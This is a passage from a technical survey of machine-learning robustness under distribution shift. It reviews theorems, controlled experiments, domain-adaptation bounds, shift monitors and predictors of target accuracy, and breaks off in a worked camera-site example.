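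Feature contamination conflicts with the broader claim in *Domain Feature Collapse* that supervised training on a single domain inevitably removes domain information. The network that Zhang and colleagues study also trains on a single domain, yet the outputs of its hidden neurons vary with the background. *Domain Feature Collapse* concedes that full compression may not occur in practice. It extends its argument to partial compression with Fano's inequality, which relates low mutual information to a high rate of detection errors.

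Even complete collapse would not protect a classifier from a shift, because mutual information depends on the distribution of the inputs. If a feature never varies in training, every representation has zero information about it on the training distribution. For example, Aaronson and colleagues describe a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" when a pixel is yellow. In training the pixel is always red, so the rule's output carries no information about its colour. Only a representation that stayed the same for all possible values of the domain features would protect the classifier, and the theorem does not guarantee this.

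### Consequences for the low-density argument

None of these theorems proves the first premise of the low-density argument, that domain-variant features place many target inputs where the source density is low. Zhang and colleagues build this premise into their data by using a background feature that has no values in common between the two domains. In the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, the premise holds only if the minority is small.

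Geometric skew best supports the second premise, that training barely constrains the classifier where source data are rare. The max-margin classifier labels all the training cows on sand correctly, but these few cows have clear shapes and do not determine how it labels unclear ones. The test with greenish cats and dogs agrees with this, since more greenish training pictures made the failure smaller. Statistical skew is different, because duplicating examples makes a network more vulnerable without leaving any region emptier. The cause is the relative frequency of examples, which affects the course of training even when the network has seen every combination.

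Feature contamination requires a change to the second premise. The background weights grow because source examples push them steadily upwards, not because training leaves them undetermined. The resulting scores are too low when the background changes sign. More source data of the same kind would not fix this, since the theorem already gives the network a fresh batch of examples at every step. Adding examples with negative background values would help, because they would bring the average background value closer to zero.

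The theorems give less support for the third premise, that the output in low-density regions is often wrong. Geometric skew produces wrong labels for animals with unclear shapes, but the number of wrong labels depends on the data. Feature contamination guarantees a high loss, but the labels may still be correct. Domain feature collapse concerns detecting foreign inputs and does not predict classification errors.

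The proofs cover linear classifiers, two-layer networks with fixed output weights, and idealised representations, but real networks have many layers, and real shifts change relevant and irrelevant features together. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that their linear classifiers do not use the spurious feature when both skews are absent. Their ResNet, trained on almost the same kind of task, remained somewhat vulnerable in that case, so the two skews are not the only causes of its vulnerability.

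## Controlled experiments on altered features and distant inputs

Researchers can study larger networks than the proofs cover by running controlled experiments, in which they choose how the test data differ from the training data.

### Planted cues

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, trained a five-layer network on 20,000 photographs of celebrities to tell whether the person wears glasses. They saved every picture with glasses at a lower JPEG quality, a change that people can barely see. The network's error was 2% on new pictures altered in the same way, but rose to 65% when the pictures without glasses had the lower quality instead. A network that relied only on quality would have been wrong almost every time, so this one must have used the glasses as well.

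To discourage the network from using quality, they added a penalty for giving different predictions to several pictures of the same person with glasses. The error on the reversed pictures fell to 28%, or to 13% when each pair consisted of one photograph saved at two qualities. Adding these copies without the penalty barely changed the error, because low quality still went with glasses. However, penalizing different predictions across different pictures of each person raised the error on familiar pictures from 2% to 13%, since the network had lost a useful cue.

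Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, added even simpler cues to the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one version of their data set, shiftMNIST, the position of a single pixel near the left edge of each training image revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images, but its error rate was 73.8% when the pixel was missing. In the other version, each digit had its own type of background texture. When the researchers paired digits and textures at random, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% that random guessing would give.

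They attribute these failures to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which measures only how well a network predicts the training labels. Once the pixel predicts the label perfectly, also using the digit's shape barely lowers the loss. Their alternative loss adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the part of the representation that the first one doesn't use. Training then removes label information from that part, so the first classifier has to use all of that information. In networks of the same design, the new loss lowered the error from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. The paper's headline improvement of almost 38 points is larger because it compares the new method with the ResNet, a different design.

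Image quality, the pixel and the textures are domain-variant features like the grass behind the cows, because their relation to the label changes. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested rotation, which had no relation to the label. They trained a network on digits, only a few of which were rotated, and it did poorly on rotated test digits. Their penalty, applied to rotated copies of the same digit, reduced the error to 10%.

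Pretraining helped only partly with a misleading cue. In another task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a five-layer network to distinguish women from men in images where mostly the men wore glasses. Its error rose from 2.0% to 38.5% when mostly the women wore them. The error of logistic regression on features from Inception V3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, rose from 5.5% to 30.3%.

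### Where networks place their decision boundaries

A network can also come to depend on a cue that nobody planted. In a 2020 workshop paper, *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues looked for such cues by measuring each image's margin, the size of the smallest change that makes the network label it differently. They restricted the changes to one band of spatial frequencies at a time. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. A small margin in a band means that the network's decision boundary is close to the image in that direction.

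Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had small margins in every frequency band, so they were using fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the images. The filtered images look practically the same to people. The average change to a test image was 0.025, while robustness tests commonly allow changes of up to 1 on the same scale. Yet networks trained on the originals did badly on the filtered images, while networks trained on the filtered images did equally well on both and had large margins at high frequencies. Ignoring the fine detail reduced accuracy only slightly. A DenseNet, another common type of image network, was right 89.7% of the time when trained on the filtered images and 93.0% when trained on the originals.

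As with the two collections of social-media posts, a symmetric distance cannot explain why only one direction of transfer failed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the failure to networks placing boundaries only along features that help separate the training classes. To check whether the pattern came only from the network's design, they swapped high and low frequencies in the training images. For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved with the useful information.

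They also tried synthetic data with 100 dimensions, of which one determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. A change of 2.5 along the useful dimension was typically enough to alter the network's prediction. Along the most sensitive noise direction for each input, it typically took 12.4, but 4.9 was enough for one input in twenty. So the network was much less sensitive to noise than to the useful feature. But shifting 20 features by 1.5 each, as in the earlier example, moves an input by 6.7, which could alter some predictions if the shift happened to follow a sensitive direction.

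Removing unneeded information made the networks more robust in the frequency experiment. However, the filter removed exactly the information that differed between the two sets, which a user would have to know in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also point out that position, lighting and colour cannot be filtered out this way. They could not explain why the networks used fine detail that was hardly needed. Later work on skews and feature contamination offers possible reasons.

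### Unfamiliar values and misleading correlations

In several of these experiments, the cue in the altered images no longer predicted the label, and the combination of cue and content was also new. For example, no training picture showed glasses at the original quality. The failures could be due to the new combination, as in the low-density argument, or to the network's reliance on the cue, as in an explanation based on spurious correlation. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment in which only one of the two changes occurs.

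*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) describes experiments that tinted ImageNet photographs to create differences between training and test data. In one experiment, the tint was correlated with the class in training but not in the test, though every combination of tint and class could occur in training. In another, training photographs had no added tint and test photographs had a random one.

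| Altered feature | Does it predict the label in training? | Did the test combinations occur in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality, reversed | Yes | No |
| Planted pixel, removed | Yes | No |
| Background texture, randomised | Yes | Mostly not |
| Correlated tint | Yes | Yes |
| Unseen tint | No | No |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretrained models, including CLIP, with models of the same design trained from scratch, using effective robustness as the measure, as in the experiments with teachers and students. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tint and to photographs turned upside down. Their effective robustness to the correlated tint was close to zero, and it remained so when the researchers varied the strength of the correlation. Pretraining therefore reduced one kind of failure but not the other, which suggests that the two have different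 causes.

Their theorem about logistic regression shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature called "night" is 0 in every training photograph. Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input, so the weight on "night" never changes. If it starts at 2, it is still 2 after training, and a night photograph with the value 1 has its score raised by 2. In general, if the training inputs lie in a subspace and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent converges to

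$$\hat w = w^*_{ref} + \text{proj}_{W_{ref}^{\perp}}\, w_{init}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to all the training inputs, which training doesn't change. Pretraining can supply better starting weights in those orthogonal directions, but it can't change the result within the subspace that the training inputs span. This is an exact form of the second premise of the low-density argument, but it applies only to a linear classifier trained without weight decay, which would shrink the second term towards zero.

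The results of a larger comparison seem to conflict with this. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used images with several labelled attributes, such as shape, colour and size. This let them make one attribute correlate with the label, make some of its values rare, leave some values out of training, or combine these shifts. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target data. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, adding the others made little difference. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one.

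The difference may come from how the two groups constructed the correlation. In Jeon and colleagues' example, the training data contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test data contain all nine combinations of these colors and shapes equally often. Two thirds of the test images therefore show a combination that never occurred in training. A method that helps with unfamiliar inputs could help here, but not in the experiment with the correlated tint, where no inputs were unfamiliar.

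Jeon and colleagues also tested pretrained vision-language models, including CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4o, without training them on the source data, so a correlation planted in that data could not have misled them. These models did well on simple images but much worse on complex real-world ones. Their errors could still come from correlations in their pretraining data, which Jeon and colleagues did not control.

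*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) tests language models on artificial languages whose strings follow several rules at once. In one such language, every string has as many a's as b's, and every a comes before every b, as in "aaabbb". A prompt that starts with b breaks the second rule, and the experimenter can check whether the model still follows the first. No training string starts with b, so the training data does not determine how the model should continue the prompt. The paper points out that even a very low loss on ordinary test strings does not predict how a model handles prompts with almost no probability under the training distribution.

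### Confidence far from the data

The tint experiments compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, but a network's output can also change with an input's distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens to a classifier's confidence when an input is multiplied by an ever larger number α. Confidence here means the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. The softmax function computes each class's probability by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the classes' scores.

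The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many convex regions. A straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line from the origin through the input x, so it eventually enters a region and stays there. Within that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate gains an unlimited lead over the others.

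For example, suppose that in the last region the score for "cow" is 0.3α + 1 and the score for "camel" is 0.1α + 4. At α = 10, the network predicts "camel" with 73% confidence. The scores are equal at α = 15. The network then predicts "cow", with 95% confidence at α = 30 and 99.9% at α = 50.

The theorem applies to almost every x, provided that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. When they moved the resulting pixel values back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images. Training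 the network to have low confidence on noise raised the median factor to 45.3, but its confidence still reached 99.9% eventually.

Average confidence was lower on ordinary unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which is still far too high because none of its ten classes fits a house number. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on noise.

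### Falling back on a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline on a larger scale. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that best answer is each class's share of the training labels, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number and is trained with squared error, it is the average training value.

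Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, which included distorted photographs, drawings, skin images and Amazon reviews. They measured how unfamiliar the test inputs were by the average probability that a simple domain classifier gave to the correct domain. The higher this probability, the closer the networks' predictions usually were to the constant. The result for Amazon reviews is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified. Networks are often less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

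Their explanation is that the representation of an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, the same ones in which the representations of training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input has a larger share of its representation outside these directions, so less of it passes to the next layer. After several layers little is left, and the output comes mostly from the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. Kang and colleagues found that the bias terms alone produced an output close to the constant answer.

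Suppose a classifier scores "cow" 4 higher than "camel" for a familiar picture of a cow, and the two classes have equal biases. Its confidence in "cow" is 98%. If an unfamiliar style of picture shrinks the representation so that the difference falls to 1, the confidence drops to 73%, and at a difference of 0.4 it is 60%.

The pattern did not always hold. Digit images that Kang and colleagues had altered to mislead the network produced larger representations than ordinary digits and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimated age from face photographs, blurring moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both kinds of input were unfamiliar overall but strongly activated features the network had learned.

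### How both results can be true

Kang and colleagues' theorem covers deep ReLU networks with no bias terms before the last layer. If such a network is sufficiently deep and wide, its output is small when the representation in some layer lies almost entirely outside one particular direction. The theorem limits the length of the input to 1. Without that limit, multiplying the input by 10 would also multiply the output, before the final bias, by 10. So Hein and colleagues' conclusion can hold even for these networks. Predictions become more extreme when an input grows along a direction to which the network responds, and weaker when the input turns away from such directions.

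*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also treats the two results as correct in different circumstances. It notes that normalisation layers limit the size of activations and that softmax outputs are bounded. The softmax bound still allows confidence to approach 100%, as Hein and colleagues proved. The paper considers the constant answer more dangerous in some respects, since a plausible average arouses less suspicion than an absurd value. This is a greater concern for networks that predict numbers, because a classifier that reverts to the class frequencies usually shows low confidence.

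Neither result predicts how many labels will be wrong in a low-density region. Under Hein and colleagues' theorem, the classifier labels each distant input confidently, but the label may be correct. If a higher shape score indicates a clearer cow, confidence should increase with the score. In Kang and colleagues' account, shrinking all score differences by the same factor lowers confidence without changing any labels. Errors appear only when the remaining signal is too weak or favors the wrong label. If the signal disappears, the classifier gives every input the most common training label. If cows made up 70% of the training data but 30% of the target data, that label would be wrong for 70% of target inputs.

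The training loss also affects what the network does in such cases. An ordinary classifier has to pick a class even when its output has returned to the constant. Kang and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a label chosen without seeing the input has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. This network abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never did.

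### From a cause to an error rate

The size of the error in such an experiment depends on the researcher's choices. In the glasses experiment, picture quality was tied to the label in all of the training data, and the second test set reversed that link in every picture. In actual use, the link might be reversed in only 5% of the pictures a network has to label. If the experiment's error rates of 2% and 65% still apply, the overall error is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 65%, or about 5%. If the link is reversed in half of the pictures, the error is 33.5%. Only data from actual use can show what share of the pictures is reversed.

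Misleading cues also occur in unaltered data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen cite a 2017 analysis by Kuehlkamp and colleagues of systems that predicted a person's gender from pictures of the iris. Much of the systems' apparent accuracy came from mascara, and it dropped on pictures without cosmetics. In most natural data, though, several features change together. Jeon and colleagues give the example of iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. Its test photographs come from cameras in new places, and some animals are also much rarer than others in the training data. A rise in overall error therefore does not show how much each factor contributed.

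## Measured distance between domains compared with measured error

For natural shifts, researchers often measure the overall distance between the domains and the overall error on the target instead of measuring single features. If the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is a good guide, the error should rise with the distance, at least while the source error and λ stay the same. The errors should occur mainly on inputs far from the training data if the low-density argument is right.

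### Tagging biomedical text

Ben-David and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in 2006, in the paper that introduced their bound. The task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word with its grammatical function, such as "singular common noun". They trained the classifier on 100 labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal, about 2,500 words, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. To estimate the distance between the two domains, they trained a domain classifier on 500,000 unlabelled words from each.

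The two domains stayed the same, and only the representation changed. The raw representation had about 3 million features that record a word and its context as zeros and ones. A random projection replaced these with 200 randomly weighted sums of them. Structural correspondence learning (SCL) also produced 200 numbers, but it chose the weights using unlabelled text from both domains. It starts from pivot features, which occur often in both domains, and describes every other feature by how often it occurs with each pivot. For example, if "the previous word is *the*" is a pivot, a financial noun and a biomedical noun get similar descriptions because both often follow "the".

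| Representation | Training loss | Estimated distance | Domain classifier correct | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 95% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56% | 56.1% |
| SCL | 0.07 | 0.211 | 55% | 21.6% |

(The fourth column follows from the distance. The paper's text describes the random projection as much more accurate than the raw features, but its table shows more than twice the error.)

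The random projection and SCL made the domains almost equally hard to tell apart, but the two methods' errors differ by 34.5 percentage points. Mixing the features at random blurred the differences between financial and biomedical text, but also those between nouns and verbs, as the high training loss suggests. A representation that loses information about the label raises both the source error and λ in the bound. It raises λ because λ includes the source error of a single classifier and so can't be lower than the lowest source error in H. In the extreme case where a representation turns every word into the same number, the distance is exactly 0, and the classifier can do no better than give every word the most common tag.

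SCL had a lower error than the raw features, as its smaller distance would suggest, but the error fell by only 3.7 points while the distance fell from near its maximum of 2 to 0.211. The experiment shows that making the domains look alike is not enough to keep the error low, but with three representations and one pair of domains, it cannot establish how error depends on distance in general.

### Weighing source labels against target labels

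The 2010 paper used distance for a practical decision. Suppose a user has many labelled source examples and a few labelled target examples. Ben-David and colleagues train on both by minimising

$$\hat\varepsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h)$$

where the hats mark errors measured on the training data. With α = 1 the learner uses only target labels, and with α = 0 only source labels. If β is the share of target examples among all m labelled examples, setting α = β makes every example count equally.

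Let ĥ be the classifier that minimises this weighted error, and h_T the best classifier in H for the target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)}{m}} + 2(1-\alpha)A$$

$$A = \tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(8/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

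A accounts for the error that relying on the source can add. For any classifier, the weighted error differs from the target error by 1 − α times the difference between source and target error, and that difference is at most half the divergence plus λ. The proof applies this bound twice, once to get from the target error of h_T to its weighted error and once to get from the weighted error of ĥ back to its target error, which explains the factor of 2.

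The term with the two square roots covers sampling error and is smallest when every example counts equally. Suppose 200 of 2,000 labelled examples come from the target, so β = 0.1. The first square root is then 1 at α = 0.1, 1.67 at α = 0.5 and 3.16 at α = 1, where the learner in effect has only the 200 target examples. The best α balances this increase in sampling error against the error from using source data.

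Ben-David and colleagues found the best α after dropping constants and logarithms. With m_T target labels and m_S source labels, the part of the bound that depends on α is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}} + (1-\alpha)A$$

Moving from α = 1 to a very small source weight w lowers the sampling error by about w√(d/m_T) and raises the penalty for using the source by wA. Source data can therefore lower the bound only if √(d/m_T) is larger than A, or equivalently if m_T is less than d/A². For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, d is 1,601, and the paper sets A at 0.715 to resemble its review data, so the threshold is 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130 target labels. Above that threshold, the bound is lowest when the source is ignored, even if source data are unlimited.

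For a user with 1,600 source labels, the paper's formula gives these weights:

| Target labels | Their share of all labels | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 3,200 | 0.67 | 1 |

The exact threshold is not very reliable, because it depends on constants that the calculation leaves out. With the theorem's constants and logarithm included, and A still at 0.715, the threshold would be more than 300,000.

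### Distance and error in product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews of five kinds of products, with 1,600 labelled reviews for each. Clothing was always the target. They plotted the measured error against α for source domains at different distances from the target and for different numbers of source and target labels, then compared the curves with an approximation of the bound.

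The curves had similar shapes. More distant source domains led to higher target error, while more target labels lowered the error and raised the best α. In each case, the α that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low measured error. With enough labelled clothing reviews, adding any number of reviews from another domain no longer helped.

The values themselves did not match, and Ben-David and colleagues did not expect them to. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, which is the error of random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues also left out λ, which they assumed was negligible for reviews. If so, few errors come from a change in the labelling rule, and the test is more favourable to distance than most uses would be. Clothing was the only target, so at most four other domains could serve as sources.

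The paper also extends the bound to several sources, where the distance depends on whether one measures it before or after combining them. Suppose one source contains only dark photographs and another only bright ones, while half of the target photographs are dark. If some pair of classifiers in H disagrees exactly on the dark photographs, each source has an HΔH-divergence of 1 from the target, but an equal mixture of the two has a divergence of 0. Someone ranking the sources separately would therefore rate both equally poor and miss that they match the target when combined. The bound for the mixture requires a classifier that works on both the mixture and the target, whereas the bound based on separate distances only requires, for each source, some classifier that works on that source and the target.

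### Equal distances with opposite effects

Even the exact distance between two domains does not determine how the error changes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the loss of accuracy as

$$\varepsilon_T(h)-\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\left(\frac{T(x,y)}{S(x,y)}-1\right)\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\right]$$

When the source covers the target, this is the earlier formula for target error as weighted source error, with the source error subtracted. Examples that the classifier gets right contribute nothing, so the change in error depends only on how much probability the shift moves into or out of the mistake region, the set of labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong.

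Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%. The total variation distance, which is half the variation divergence, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one domain into the other.

| What moves | Total variation | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the probability, from correctly labelled to mislabelled examples | 0.05 | 15% |
| 5%, in the opposite direction | 0.05 | 5% |
| 60%, from some correctly labelled examples to others | 0.60 | 10% |

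The total variation limits the size of the change in error, as in Feng and Tian's version of the first bound. Nguyen and colleagues give a limit twice as large. The limit applies in both directions, so error can also fall a lot when the distance is large.

In real data, accuracy is sometimes higher after a shift. Nguyen and colleagues studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are pretrained on millions of artificial tables and then classify the rows of a new table without further training. They used seven ordinary tables, such as medical records and bank data, and seven data sets of images or texts that a pretrained network had converted into numbers. Accuracy on the shifted part of Adult Income was 9.4 percentage points higher than on familiar data, but on Covertype it was 83.5 points lower.

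They wanted a monitor that raises an alarm when accuracy falls and stays silent when the data change harmlessly. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven harmless. They set each monitor to raise a false alarm on about 5% of batches without any shift. Averaging their results over each group of seven gives these alarm rates:

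| What the monitor uses | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest familiar inputs | 86% | 86% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples | 94% | 83% |
| The classifier's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, with the network TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The nearest-neighbour monitor was as likely to raise an alarm for a harmless shift as for a harmful one, so an alarm from such a monitor gives little information about accuracy. Distance and harm could still be related in these data, because this kind of monitor reacts to any difference too large to be due to chance, and a small shift and a huge one can both set it off every time.

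CALD, the method Nguyen and colleagues propose, builds on the disagreement-based error estimates described earlier. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on labelled familiar examples while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. If retraining achieves both easily, CALD raises an alarm. The monitor that used only the highest class probability did almost as well without retraining. The rates for CALD may also slightly overstate its performance, since Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate using known shifted data, although they report similar average results with a fixed rate.

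Nguyen and colleagues separated distance from harm completely in an artificial example with two features, by moving all the inputs along the boundary between two classes. This changes the data but causes no errors. CALD stayed near chance when the inputs moved by 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised alarms at 2.1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor based on features alone can track harm perfectly, because the region where the classifier makes mistakes depends on labels that the monitor doesn't have.

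### Ranking individual inputs

A user might still be able to guess where the mistake region lies. If the low-density argument is right, a target input far from the training data should be more likely to fall in it. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, using six image collections with four to ten domains each. They trained a classifier on all but one of a collection's domains and used the remaining domain as the target, which made 32 tasks. With nine classifiers and nine scores for each task, they ran 2,592 experiments.

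Each score should be higher for inputs on which the classifier is less competent. Deep-KNN measures how far an input lies from its nearest training examples in the network's representation. Other scores use the network's outputs, such as the highest class probability. A third group fits a simple model to the representations of the training images and measures how poorly a new image fits it. One such model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the density of the representations as a sum of bell-shaped clusters.

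To compare the scores, Müller and colleagues set a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below. They accepted target images below the threshold and rejected the rest. The table gives the median gain in accuracy on the accepted images compared with all target images, in percentage points, with the share of accepted images in brackets:

| Images | Nearest neighbours | Highest class probability | Gaussian mixture |
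|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 11 (66%) | 7 (84%) | 2 (76%) |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 8 (82%) | 8 (84%) | 0 (92%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife, different places) | 32 (37%) | 4 (85%) | 7 (56%) |
| DomainNet (photographs and drawings) | 4 (85%) | 3 (94%) | −1 (93%) |

On the other two collections, no score gained more than 4 points.

So distance from the training data helps to find errors, but the gain also depends on how many images a score rejects. Dividing the gain by the rejected share gives the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected images. On PACS this difference is about 32 points for the nearest-neighbour score, 44 for the highest class probability and 8 for the Gaussian mixture. These figures are rough because the table contains medians. The class probability separates right from wrong answers more sharply than the nearest-neighbour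 score, which has the larger gain on PACS because it rejects twice as many images. On Terra Incognita the nearest-neighbour score has the largest difference, at about 51 points, compared with 27 for the class probability and 16 for the Gaussian mixture.

The poor results of the density scores may not count against the low-density argument, because a Gaussian mixture only estimates density and may describe a network's representation badly. The nearest-neighbour distance assumes less about the shape of the data, and it is also a crude measure of low density because it is large where training examples are sparse. Müller and colleagues do not test why the two measures behave so differently.

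The accepted images provide a stronger objection. They are about as close to the training data as ordinary source images, so if distance explained all the additional errors, accuracy on them should equal source accuracy. With the nearest-neighbour score, the two were equal for PACS and for SVIRO, one of the two collections not in the table. On the other four collections, median accuracy on the accepted images was 6 to 13 points lower than on the source. Some of the additional errors are therefore on images that are close to the training data in the network's representation. A misleading correlation could cause these errors, or the representation could have discarded the features that distinguish the images from the training data.

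Müller and colleagues also tried to choose a threshold that would restore the source accuracy. They used source data to estimate the probability of an error at each value of a score, then accepted only target images for which this probability was low enough. This worked in most tasks with a score called ViM, which combines the representation with the network's outputs, but the classifier then accepted few images. It often failed with a score based on outputs alone, for instance on Terra Incognita. The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same risk of error in both domains, and checking this requires target labels.

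Some target inputs belong to no known class, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong. When Müller and colleagues replaced part of the target data with such images, the scores based on the representation gained more accuracy than those based on outputs alone, and ViM improved the most. Distance is evidently more useful for inputs with no correct label than for unfamiliar versions of known classes.

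### Accuracy on the source as a predictor

One can also keep the two domains fixed and vary the classifier. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models with higher source accuracy tend to have higher target accuracy, and that the relation is nearly linear. Researchers call this accuracy on the line. Effective robustness, which the experiments with pretrained models used, is how far a model's target accuracy lies above such a line. If the relation always held, a user could choose the best model for a new domain using only source data.

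In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe source accuracy as an often unreliable predictor of target accuracy. They trained many vision transformers, a common type of image network, with different pretraining and settings. On PACS they trained on one of the four styles and tested on another, which gives 12 tasks. The supplement reports R², the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a straight-line fit on source accuracy. It ranges from 0.61, for training on photographs and testing on cartoons, to 0.98, for training on art and testing on photographs. The two accuracies were therefore related in every task, but in some tasks more than a third of the variation was left unexplained.

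The supplement also lists average accuracies for each kind of pretraining:

| Pretraining | PACS, source | PACS, target | Camelyon17, source | Camelyon17, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 20.1% | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Filling in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 58.0% | 24.2% | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| Images with captions (OpenAI's CLIP) | 92.1% | 69.5% | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Images with captions (LAION's CLIP) | 91.3% | 69.3% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
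| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 96.6% | 67.7% | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 92.2% | 65.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% |

Across the six models' PACS averages, the correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.99, mostly because two of the models are much weaker than the other four. Among the four strong models, the correlation is about −0.2, and the model with the highest source accuracy has lower target accuracy than either version of CLIP. In these data, the linear fit is least helpful for choosing among strong models, which is the choice a user would normally face.

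Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the target images come from hospitals that were not in the training data. The networks without pretraining had slightly higher source accuracy than those with MAE pretraining, but their target accuracy was 15 points lower. Both groups of networks had the same inputs and labels, so no distance between the hospitals' raw images could explain the gap in target accuracy. The distance between hospitals in each network's representation could differ, as the distance between domains did across the three representations for tagging.

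Peng and colleagues try to predict a neural network's target accuracy from its circuit, a graph of the internal connections that most influence its output. They compute two numbers from the circuit without using target labels. The first is for choosing among models before deployment. The second compares a model's circuit on new data with its circuit on familiar data, so that a user can monitor the model over time. They report that these numbers correlate with actual accuracy 13.4% and 34.1% better, on average, than existing predictors.

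The advantage over source accuracy is smaller if only the ranking of the models matters. One version of the circuit measure ranked the models better than source accuracy did in ten of the 12 PACS tasks and worse in the other two, but its rank correlation was never more than 0.07 higher. Average thresholded confidence, a predictor from the earlier comparison with critics, was much less consistent, with an R² between 0.13 and 0.86.

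The relation also matters to people who design networks, since most of them compare designs by source accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares many vision transformer designs under shift and concludes that lessons drawn from source accuracy may not hold there. Quick methods that rank designs without training them were also much worse at predicting accuracy on shifted data than on source data.

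### What a correlation across domains can establish

A correlation between distance and error can be useful even if distance causes none of the errors. Suppose a network that identifies animals is used at three new camera sites. The lighting at each site differs from the lighting in the training data, and some animals at each site were rare in training. The network is wrong on 80% of the rare animals and 10% of the others, whatever the lighting.

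| Site | Distance due to lighting | Share of rare animals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 5% | 13.5% |
| B | 0.8 | 10% | 17.0% |
| C | 1.2 | 15% | 20.5% |

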